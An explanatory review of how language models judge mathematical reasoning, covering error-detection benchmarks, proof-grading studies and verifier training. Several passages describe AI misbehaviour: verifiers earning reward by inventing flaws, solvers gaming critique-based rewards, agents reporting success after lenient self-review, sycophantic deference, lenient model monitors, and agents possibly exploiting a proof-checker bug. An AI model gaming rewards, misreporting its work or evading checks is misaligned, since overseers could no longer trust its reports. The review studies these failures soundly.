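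The two studies also show that models sometimes signal that they are repairing an error. In another problem, the altered solution claimed that 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and corrected it to 33. Mistral Large said it would correct any mistakes and then used 33, but never identified the error. The models that von Recum and colleagues tested often wrote "wait" before rejecting an inserted statement.

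This difference affects judging because a model that has pointed out an error can use it to reject the solution. If the model writes the right number or supplies a missing step without mentioning the error, its reasoning may contain nothing that counts against the solution. DeepSeek R1 did something in between when it noticed the missing subtraction in Henry's bike trip but excused it.

However, the models in these experiments only had to continue the altered reasoning, not judge it. A model could repair a flawed solution when told to finish it and still reject the same solution when told to grade it. To link silent repair to acceptance, researchers would have to give the same model the same flawed text with both instructions and check whether the flaws it silently repairs are the ones it accepts when grading.

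Repair also isn't always a failure, since people can disagree about whether a small omission is a mistake. It is clearly an error when the judge fills in something the problem doesn't justify, such as the number of pencils Ann gave away when the question no longer mentions it.

### Agreeing with whoever presents the argument

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. It could make a judge accept a flawed rationale because a user seems to believe it. If so, the judge should rate the same rationale more favorably when it is presented as the user's own view than when it is presented as anonymous text.

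Sun and colleagues liken their results to sycophancy, since in both cases a model is not vigilant enough about bad reasoning. But their prompt casts the judge as a teacher marking homework, which gives it little reason to please whoever wrote the solution. Sycophancy also doesn't explain why, under the same prompt, judges rejected almost all solutions with wrong answers but accepted many with right answers.

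Aravindan and Kejriwal tested whether models defer to another source. After a correct equation, they added a false one, such as 3/4 × 4000 = −8528, and attributed it to the author of the problem. Average accuracy fell by only 3 points, though Llama 3.1 8B lost 17 and GPT-5.2 lost none. In one case, after the false claim that 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B reinterpreted the question and answered 60 instead of 45, without using the number 4.

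This is weak evidence about sycophancy in judging. The models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, and the claim came from a third party instead of the user. Many of the false equations were also absurd, and a plausible mistake might have been more persuasive. The result can't be compared directly with the 18-point loss from wrong arithmetic, because the wrong arithmetic replaced the correct equation, while the false claim left it in place.

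Authority can matter more when it is credible. Aravindan and Kejriwal cite work by Mammen and colleagues, which found that endorsements from higher authorities influenced models more, and that wrong endorsements from experts made models less accurate and more confident in their wrong answers. Yeadon and colleagues' false answer keys had a similar effect on judges. But deference to authority isn't simply a tendency to approve, because it can also make a judge too strict when an answer key contradicts a sound solution.

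### Which explanation fits which error

The table matches the explanations to the main kinds of error. The matches are tentative because most of the studies were not designed to compare causes.

| Error | Best fit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting missing or shuffled steps | Silent repair, helped by a matching answer | Some judges notice the flaw and excuse it |
| Accepting a solution that uses a missing premise | Silent repair | The judge can't derive the missing information |
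| Accepting a partial truth | Belief bias, if the conclusion is believable | The judge may only have overlooked a condition |
| Rejecting a valid argument with an odd conclusion | Belief bias | Reasoning first removes most of the effect |
| Accepting a user's mistaken argument | Sycophancy | The judge may also find the argument convincing |

Outcome-based training and fluency are missing from the middle column because neither predicts a particular kind of error. Training could strengthen several of the other proposed causes, for instance by making a model better at repairing solutions or more confident in its own answers. Polished writing could make any flaw harder to notice.

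Researchers could test the effect of training by comparing copies of one model before and after outcome-based training. They would also need a copy that learned to solve equally well by imitating written solutions, without any reward for correct answers. If false acceptance rose only in the rewarded copy, the reward would be the likely cause. If it rose in both, better solving would be a more likely cause, perhaps because the model silently repairs errors as it reads. If the gap between solving problems and detecting wrong reasoning was just as large before training, they would need another explanation.

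All the copies would judge the same sound and flawed rationales, with the same right answers. The researchers could then change one thing at a time: the polish of the writing, the believability of the conclusion, how easily a reader can repair the flaw, or whether the rationale comes from the user. They would have to report errors on both sound and flawed rationales, and they should use only problems that every copy can solve. Otherwise, a trained copy might accept more flawed rationales simply because it can solve more of the problems.

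## Finding errors that models make on their own, and training models to find them

Researchers created most of the flawed rationales discussed so far by deleting a step, shuffling the lines or asking a model for a circular argument. The errors that models make while trying to solve a problem may be easier to catch, because many lead to a wrong answer, or harder, because nobody designed them to fit a category. Yeadon and colleagues used such errors in physics, and mathematicians have since graded thousands of proofs written by models.

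### Locating the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) made error detection a task with an exact answer. A model receives a problem and a solution whose steps are numbered from 0. It must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. In the faulty box solution, step 0 lists the edges, step 1 equates the volume with their sum and step 2 calculates 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the correct answer is 1. A step can be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, an unwarranted assumption or a misused concept.

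The task stops at the earliest error because later steps are hard to label. In step 2 of the box solution, for example, the arithmetic is correct but the method is wrong, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to call the step an error.

The benchmark has 3,400 cases, mostly from competitions, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). It scores judges with the F1 measure that Zhang and colleagues also used, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. A judge that rejects a flawed solution but names the wrong step gets no credit, so a low score doesn't always mean the judge accepts bad reasoning.

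When ProcessBench appeared, process reward models generalised poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They often did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, was about as good as GPT-4o, and the reasoning model o1-mini was better than both.

Those models are now old, but good step labels still matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several ways to train a process reward model. Its method beat ordinary supervised training by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM did best overall because it was trained on many more labelled steps. A model trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is far from reliable, since its 7-billion-parameter version accepted about a third of the VAIR solutions.

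The first error in a proof may matter less than a later one. A long proof may have a harmless notation slip in step 2 and a fatal gap in step 9. So in *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones.

### Experts and models grade the same proofs

The most favourable result for models comes from *The Open Proof Corpus*, which contains 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen judges, all former participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their national selections, marked each proof correct or incorrect. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time in a single pass and 90.8% by majority vote over five passes. Two human judges who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

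The human figure and GPT-5's score both measure agreement with human judges, not accuracy, so the comparison is fair. If the judges' mistakes are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, and even a perfect model would agree with them only about 95% of the time. However, the two figures come from different samples, because the researchers measured human agreement on about 500 proofs from the whole corpus.

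GPT-5's accuracy sets upper limits on its rates of false acceptance and false rejection, but doesn't give the rates themselves. About 105 of the 292 proofs were correct and 187 were wrong, and GPT-5 gave about 31 wrong verdicts per pass. It therefore accepted at most 17% of the wrong proofs, if every error was a false acceptance, and rejected at most 30% of the correct ones, if every error was a false rejection. Other models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

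Among the models that both wrote and judged proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at both tasks. GPT-5 and Grok 4 judged more accurately, but they were too new to have written any of the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini were each least accurate when judging their own proofs, with o3 at 76.9%. This is a problem for anyone who asks a model to check its own work.

An automatic grader can misgrade individual proofs even when its average grades correlate highly with human ones. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), experts and an automatic grader marked 840 solutions by 14 models to Olympiad-style problems. Across the models, the grader's average grades and the experts' had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. A grader that gave every solution one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. The paper recommends using the grader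 alongside human checks when individual results have to be right.

Models have more trouble with university-level proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs of 272 problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs, and the table gives results for three of them. For GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the false rejection rates are calculated from the published pass rates and false acceptance rates, and d′ and c are calculated from both error rates.

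| Judge | Wrong proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2.5% | 1.3 | −1.3 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the most proofs that passed (86.4%), but GPT-5.2 Pro's grades matched the experts' most closely. GPT-5.2 Pro didn't write any of the proofs, so the study doesn't show how it ranks as a solver.

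Some of the false acceptances are less serious than the term suggests. The experts gave 0.75 to a proof with one small, isolated mistake, and this counted as a failure, so a judge that gave the same proof 0.9 would have falsely accepted it. The format may also have made the judges less accurate, since they had to give a score before writing their justification.

Leniency also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, the average scores from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 lower than the experts', apparently because the models penalised routine steps that experts let pass. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16 and 0.17), while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. This is modest evidence that the look of a proof influences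 some judges.

Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. The correlation between its grades and the experts' grades fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the original scheme, so a judge that followed the new one faithfully should have agreed with them less.

### Similar ability, different thresholds

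Kong and colleagues collected 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs written by models and had experts mark the errors in each. They also used an automatic verifier to measure how well the same models write such proofs. The table shows seven of the eleven configurations they tested, again with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Wrong proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | d′ | c |
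|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 26.7% | 21.1% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 62.1% | 3.6% | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 35.0% | 33.1% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 51.0% | 6.0% | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0% | 44.8% | 8.5% | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0% | 61.3% | 4.8% | 1.4 | −1.0 |

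Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than twice as many wrong proofs as GPT-5.5. By this calculation, it was no worse at telling valid proofs from wrong ones, but it had a lower threshold for accepting proofs. Intern-S2 had about the same d′, even though it proved fewer than half as many problems as GPT-5.5. Kong and colleagues rank the judges by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on valid and wrong proofs, which favours balanced thresholds. GPT-5.5 scores 76.0 on this measure and Opus 4.8 scores 54.4.

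These d′ values rest on the usual assumption of bell curves with equal width. The proofs are also unusually hard to judge, because the researchers dropped those on which Intern-S2's repeated verdicts agreed. This selection probably explains part of the difference from *The Open Proof Corpus*, where GPT-5 accepted at most 17% of the wrong proofs. Because of it, the 27% and 62% figures don't show how often these models accept wrong proofs in general.

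GPT-5.5 was the best both at writing proofs and at judging whether proofs were correct. When the judges' reasons also had to match the experts', DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, 65.1 to 64.9. Under this stricter scoring, GPT-5.5's accuracy on wrong proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or inadequate reasons. The model gpt-oss-120b compared the reasons with the experts' notes, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.

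In 94 of its 95 false rejections, GPT-5.5 treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a choice of notation as a serious error. Most of the wrong proofs it accepted contained reasoning errors (66%) or structural errors such as an incomplete argument (22%). In its own failed proofs, those two types accounted for only 30%. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that avoids an error when writing proofs may still miss it when judging them. This is plausible, but the 66% and 22% also depend on how common each type was among the wrong proofs GPT-5.5 had to judge.

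On 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests, models that were better at proving rejected more wrong proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). The overall judging score correlated only weakly with proving (0.21). GPT-5.5 accepted 53% of the valid proofs of these problems, while Opus 4.8 accepted 96%. The better provers were therefore stricter, but it isn't clear that they were better judges.

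One way to control how strictly proofs are judged is to combine several verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared panels that accept a proof only if every member does with panels that follow the majority. Requiring unanimity made accepted proofs more likely to be valid, but majority voting accepted more of the valid proofs. The best cheap open models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts as often as frontier models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost, although the best judge varied from sample to sample.

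Giving a proof partial credit is harder than judging whether it is correct, and remains an open problem. *RefGrader* (2025), which has models mark proofs from 0 to 7, points out that a model may be unable to complete the approach a student started, even if it can solve the problem another way. Using several reference solutions in a multi-step grading process improved the grading substantially. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, where models judged only whether a proof was correct, one reference solution made no significant difference. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat the possible marks as options that the grader learns to choose between. Their method improved agreement with experts by 26.4% over an earlier specialised grader and reduced the grading error by 14%.

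### Reviewing one's own illogical steps

A model can also write an illogical step and object to it later. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the model did not prove that larger values of n have no solution.

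To find these steps, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answer eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether it contained an obviously invalid deduction and whether the solver later acknowledged the error. A person then reviewed every solution with a step that met all the criteria. Without extended thinking, Claude had answered 69 of 215 problems correctly, and the review confirmed an illogical shortcut in 13 of those 69 solutions.

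In a fresh session, the same model flagged a step in all 13 solutions, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. Its perfect record on the 13 owes a lot to how readily it objected, so that record isn't strong evidence against a weakness in judging. Claude probably had some ability to tell the two groups apart, though, because a judge that flagged 53 of the 69 at random would catch all 13 only about 2% of the time.

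The results for individual steps are more encouraging. Claude flagged 17 of the 21 confirmed illogical steps and 88 of the 1,240 others (about 7%), for a d′ of about 2.3. But false objections add up over the 18 steps of an average solution. At 7% a step, about 73% of sound solutions would get at least one, close to the actual 71%.

Some of the 40 extra flags may be correct. Arcuschin and colleagues count a flag as a false positive if their main procedure didn't confirm it, but a person reviewed only the solutions that had passed the automatic stage, so some of the other 56 may contain real faults that this stage missed. When the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the automatic stage, it flagged 24 of the 69 solutions, though no person confirmed those flags.

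The 13 hits are also less impressive than they seem, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had selected the candidates. The confirmed cases were therefore ones that a model closely related to the judge could already detect. The count leaves out any illogical steps that both models missed.

Among the other models, DeepSeek R1 flagged both of its confirmed cases and 34 of its other 170 solutions. DeepSeek-V3 flagged one of its three cases, and Qwen 72B flagged three of its ten. At least in the stronger models, some illogical steps occur because the model doesn't use an ability while solving that it shows when asked to judge. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern with faulty questions.

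### Rewarding a verifier for its criticisms

Developers can train a model specifically to judge reasoning. Unlike process reward models, some verifiers write a critique before giving a score, which lets them reason about gaps between steps. *The Open Proof Corpus* used its human verdicts as the reward for training such a verifier, built on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Training raised accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8% when the model judged each proof once, and from 71.3% to 88.1% with voting. The training and test proofs came from the same collection, and the gain was smaller on other data.

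However, a verifier rewarded for the right verdict can earn the full reward by inventing a flaw in a bad proof and giving the proof a low score, just as a solver can earn the full reward for a right answer with bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training a second model to check the verifier's criticisms.

They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions and had a model write proofs, and experts scored a sample of these. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound overall with minor errors or omissions, and 0 means fatally flawed. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the initial reward for the verifier is:

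R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the response contains both a critique and a score, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives a score of 0.5 to a proof whose correct score is 0 receives a reward of 0.5.

Experts next rated the verifier's critiques, and a meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. It checks whether the alleged problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward then became:

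R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. Since the terms are multiplied, a critique that gives a correct score but invents a problem now receives little or no reward. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The improvement was therefore in the reasons given for the scores, but the meta-verifier that measured it also supplied R_meta for the reward.

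The solver needed training too. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They changed its reward to:

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta)

In this formula, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the solver's own score and R_meta rates the solver's self-assessment. A valid proof with an accurate self-assessment gets a reward of 1. A fundamentally flawed proof gets 0.24 if the solver describes the flaws correctly, but 0 if it rates the proof as perfect.

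As the solver improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, experts labelled them with the help of the verifier's critiques. Later the process ran automatically:

1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a problem, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the majority decides whether the problem is real.
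3. If enough critiques with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no problem survives, it gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or out of the data.

This replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks. The procedure depends on alleged errors being easier to check than to find. It also needs the meta-verifier to filter out false objections, which add up over critiques as they do over steps. If each critique had a 1% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw, 64 unfiltered critiques would wrongly reject 47% of valid proofs.

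The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it kept a pool of proofs for each problem, wrote 64 critiques of each proof and revised the proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the final proofs, and the fully solved problems were those whose proofs had passed all 64 critiques. This is good evidence that a trained verifier can guide a solver to valid proofs, but it doesn't show how often the verifier accepts wrong proofs from other sources.

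### What each part of the training changes

Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2 with a similar method and tested it after each addition on 94 proofs held out from training. The d′ and c values are again calculated from the published rates. Each row adds to the one above it except where noted.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 48.4% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
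| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 32.7% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons instead | 66.1% | 27.9% | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| More expert-labelled difficult proofs | 56.8% | 20.2% | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| More valid proofs | 81.4% | 23.0% | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Accept only if eight passes agree | 79.4% | 15.0% | 1.9 | +0.1 |

Rewarding the verdict mostly made the model stricter. Adding difficult proofs, most of them wrong, made it stricter still without improving d′. The largest gain came from adding about 1,200 valid proofs, which the researchers made by having models repair flawed ones as the experts suggested. A verifier trained mainly on wrong proofs can earn high rewards by rejecting, so it needs valid proofs that look similar to learn the difference.

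On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs and 20.0% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.2. The much smaller verifier did better, but the sample is small, and the verifier may have trained on other proofs of the same problems.

### Does practice at one task improve the other?

Chen and colleagues found that training small Qwen2.5 models to solve problems did not reliably make them better judges, but training them to judge was more effective at improving their solving. They also compared how well copies trained for each task solved problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

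| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Average tokens, trained to solve | Average tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion parameters | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion parameters | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained to judge solutions, and never rewarded for solving problems, solved them about as well on average as models trained to solve, and wrote much less. They also recovered more often when researchers made them continue solutions with planted mistakes. In some cases, though, they did worse. On AIME 2025, a difficult math competition, the largest model scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to solve.

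The transfer is less surprising if judging involves solving. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, and a model can often find that out by working through the problem itself. The copies trained to judge may therefore have practised both tasks, while the copies trained to solve never had to evaluate a solution they were given. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the smallest and largest models, 22.7% and 40.3%. The middle model averaged 29.4%, almost the same as with judging alone. Chen and colleagues didn't test larger models or subjects other than mathematics.

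A model can also get better at solving problems when a separate program checks its reasoning. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on its own solutions to GSM8K problems. When it kept only solutions that passed checks of the reasoning, including the arithmetic, its accuracy on harder problems from MATH rose from 45.5% to 51.2%. Keeping every solution with a right answer raised it to about 47%, and keeping solutions without any check lowered it to 41.4%. The arithmetic check was lenient, because it passed any solution in which it found no expressions to test.

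*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) used a trained verifier in the solver's training. The solver wrote an answer and revised it over several rounds of critique, and the reward depended only on the last answer. Its first attempts became right about 30% more often in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had already stopped improving the model. The reward alone didn't ensure this, since the solver could have learned to write careless first attempts and rely on the critiques to fix them.

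## Using a model as a plausible reasoner or as a logical checker

In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, the mathematician George Polya distinguishes demonstrative reasoning, which settles a question as a mathematical proof does, from plausible reasoning, which only makes a conclusion more credible, as a lawyer's circumstantial evidence does. The main task in demonstrative reasoning is to tell a proof from a guess, while in plausible reasoning it is to tell a more reasonable guess from a less reasonable one. Polya holds that mathematicians need both, because they have to guess a theorem before they can prove it.

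In one common pattern of plausible reasoning, A implies B and B turns out to be true, so A becomes more credible. A judge follows this pattern when it passes a rationale because of its answer. For example, sound reasoning about a 1 by 2 by 3 box gives a volume of 6, so a rationale that ends in 6 is more likely to be sound. This inference is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the rationale multiplied the edges or added them, since both give 6.

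A model used as a plausible reasoner can suggest answers, explanations, objections or proof ideas for someone else to test. A model used as a logical checker gives a verdict that other people or programs rely on without repeating the check, so it has to act as a skeptic. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, taken from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, between a prover who wants to establish a claim and a skeptic who refuses to believe it unless compelled.

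### The argument against using a model as a checker

Skill at solving problems does not guarantee skill at judging rationales, and models tend to accept rationales that sound plausible or end in the expected answer. A model's approval is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is valid.

Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at judging solutions. GPT-5 solved nearly all the problems in VAIR, a set of flawed solutions with right answers, but accepted almost half of the flawed solutions. The two skills are still related, and some of the newest models are strong at both. GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's impossible mechanics problems, and GPT-5.5 was best at both writing and judging proofs in the study by Kong and colleagues. A high solving score is some reason to expect good judging, but anyone who relies on a model as a judge still needs to measure its errors.

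A matching answer clearly makes models more likely to accept a rationale, since false answer keys made judges pass wrong physics solutions that they would otherwise have flagged. Plausible wording and believable conclusions seem to matter less for current models. They rejected most of the pompous circular arguments in VAIR, and reasoning before answering removed most of the belief bias in syllogisms.

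Any judge, human or not, should give little weight to polish when the writer is a model. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao said that AI arguments "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong. If sound and flawed rationales look equally good, a judge can't tell them apart by appearance.

Whether an approval is weak evidence depends on the judge's two error rates and on how many of the rationales it sees are flawed.

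### What an approval is worth

Let r be the share of all rationales that are flawed, s the share of sound ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of flawed ones that it accepts. Then:

flawed share of accepted rationales = r × f / (r × f + (1 − r) × s)

Suppose two judges each pass 95% of sound rationales, but one catches 83% of flawed ones and the other catches 52%. These catch rates are roughly the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5 on VAIR. The table compares the two judges, and each row starts with 1,000 rationales.

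| Flawed at the start | Judge catches | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Flawed share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83% | 760 | 34 | 4% |
| 200 | 52% | 760 | 96 | 11% |
| 500 | 83% | 475 | 85 | 15% |
| 500 | 52% | 475 | 240 | 34% |

The source of the rationales matters as much as the judge. The better judge leaves an error share of 15% in the bad batch, which is higher than the 11% the worse judge leaves in the good batch.

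The same rates also determine how much evidence a single verdict provides. An approval from the better judge multiplies the odds that a rationale is sound by 0.95 / 0.17, or about 5.6. An approval from the worse judge only doubles those odds. In Polya's terms, either approval makes the conclusion more credible without proving it.

Rejections are stronger evidence than approvals here. A rejection multiplies the odds that a rationale is flawed by about 17 for the better judge and 10 for the worse one, because both judges seldom reject sound work. On the hard proofs that Kong and colleagues collected, an approval from the lenient Claude Opus 4.8 multiplied the odds that a proof was valid by only about 1.6, while a rejection multiplied the odds that it was flawed by about 10.5. For the stricter GPT-5.5, the figures were 3.0 for approvals and 3.5 for rejections. A lenient judge's objections therefore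 deserve much more trust than its approvals.

The table overstates how many flawed rationales a judge would accept on tasks with a short final answer. Its catch rates come from flawed solutions with right answers, and the same models rejected at least 97% of solutions with wrong answers. Suppose that 180 of the 200 flawed rationales end in a wrong answer, and that the worse judge catches 97% of those and 52% of the other 20. It then accepts about 15 flawed rationales instead of 96, and the flawed share of accepted rationales drops from 11% to 2%. Proofs can't be screened this way, because the theorem already states the conclusion and the judge has only the argument to check.

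### Why a second judge may add little

One remedy is to accept a rationale only if two judges approve it. How much this helps depends on whether the second judge misses the same flaws as the first. The next table starts with 1,000 rationales, 200 of them flawed, and a first judge that catches 52% of the flawed ones. Each second check passes 95% of the sound rationales that the first judge accepted. A check with the "same blind spots" also passes every flawed rationale that the first judge accepted.

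| Second check | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | Flawed share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 96 | 11.2% |
| Catches 52%, same blind spots | 722 | 96 | 11.7% |
| Catches 52%, independent errors | 722 | 46 | 6.0% |
| Catches 40%, independent errors | 722 | 58 | 7.4% |

A second judge with the same blind spots as the first makes the results slightly worse, because it removes some sound rationales and no flawed ones. A weaker check that fails for unrelated reasons helps much more.

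Judges that are copies of one model are far from independent. The verifier that Kong and colleagues trained accepted 81% of valid proofs and 23% of wrong ones. If eight passes had erred independently, requiring all eight to accept a proof would have cut these rates to about 19% and almost zero. The actual rates were 79% and 15%, so the passes mostly gave the same verdicts. Different models can also miss the same errors. All nine reasoning models in the VAIR study did poorly on missing steps, so adding a second model would probably not catch many of those.

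### A tutor explaining a wrong option

Suppose a student answers the question about coffee and heart attacks by choosing "smokers benefit from drinking coffee". A tutoring program with an answer key can already mark this wrong. Its task is to explain the error by pointing to the words "but only if they did not smoke".

A model can reach the right verdict and still explain it wrongly. In the study by Kong and colleagues, about a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with reasons that would have misled a student. The study used hard, university-level proofs, so the rate for school questions is probably lower, but it did not test tutoring.

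A mistake in the answer key could do more harm. If a tutor marked a correct step wrong to match the key, as the judges in the physics study usually did, it would teach the student to distrust valid reasoning.

Human review at least takes little work for multiple-choice questions. A question with four options has only three wrong ones, so a model can draft an explanation for each and a teacher can check all three once, before any student reads them.

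### An agent reviewing its own work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with software tools. Developers commonly have agents review their own work before finishing. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, models were least accurate when judging their own proofs, which is a reason for caution about relying on these reviews.

A lenient reviewer is more dangerous when the agent can make repeated attempts. Suppose an agent can't do a task, so every attempt is flawed, and its review has an independent 52% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one of three attempts passes, leading the agent to report success, is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. If the review catches 83% of flawed attempts, that chance is still 43%.

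An agent's developers can lower this risk by adding a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as running the program it wrote on test cases. They can also limit the number of attempts and pass the remaining failures to a person.

### A model helping people supervise other models

People can't read everything that AI systems write, so they may ask another model to check it for policy violations. The models that Liao and colleagues tested as judges were almost always more lenient when they checked a long list of rules at once than when they checked each rule separately. A model's approval based on checking a whole rulebook at once may therefore be weaker evidence of compliance than it appears.

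Supervisors can get more from a model by asking for specific objections that a person can check. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a case from November 2026, when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. Torres doesn't report whether experts confirmed the problems, but checking an alleged error on a given page takes far less work than reading 940 pages.

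Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, used GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. They asked it whether one part of a long proof matched its computer-checked version. In under three and a half minutes, it reported a discrepancy and gave the page and line numbers, so they could compare the two passages themselves. But they had told the model which lemma worried them, so the example doesn't show how well it would find such a discrepancy without that hint.

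### What a formal proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In David Hilbert's version of the idea, recounted in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026), a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement A is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines, B and "B implies A". A formal proof checker, which is not a language model, can therefore check every line by comparing symbols, without weighing plausibility.

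Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper strictly in this form, because such a paper would be far too long. Software such as Lean makes these proofs practical, and AI models have made them much easier to write. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), formalizing a major theorem used to require teams of volunteers, but Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 "hardly caused a stir".

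When Lean accepts a complete proof with no gaps and no added axioms, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Neither persuasive wording nor an expected answer can influence the result. Lean's core program, the kernel, can contain bugs, and one was found in 2026. A commenter on the same blog post reports that such bugs seem to matter only in deliberately constructed examples, and that a wrongly translated theorem is a more likely problem. Another reader replied that a swarm of AI agents might find a way to exploit a bug.

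In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about Lean code written by AI. As Torres summarises them:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

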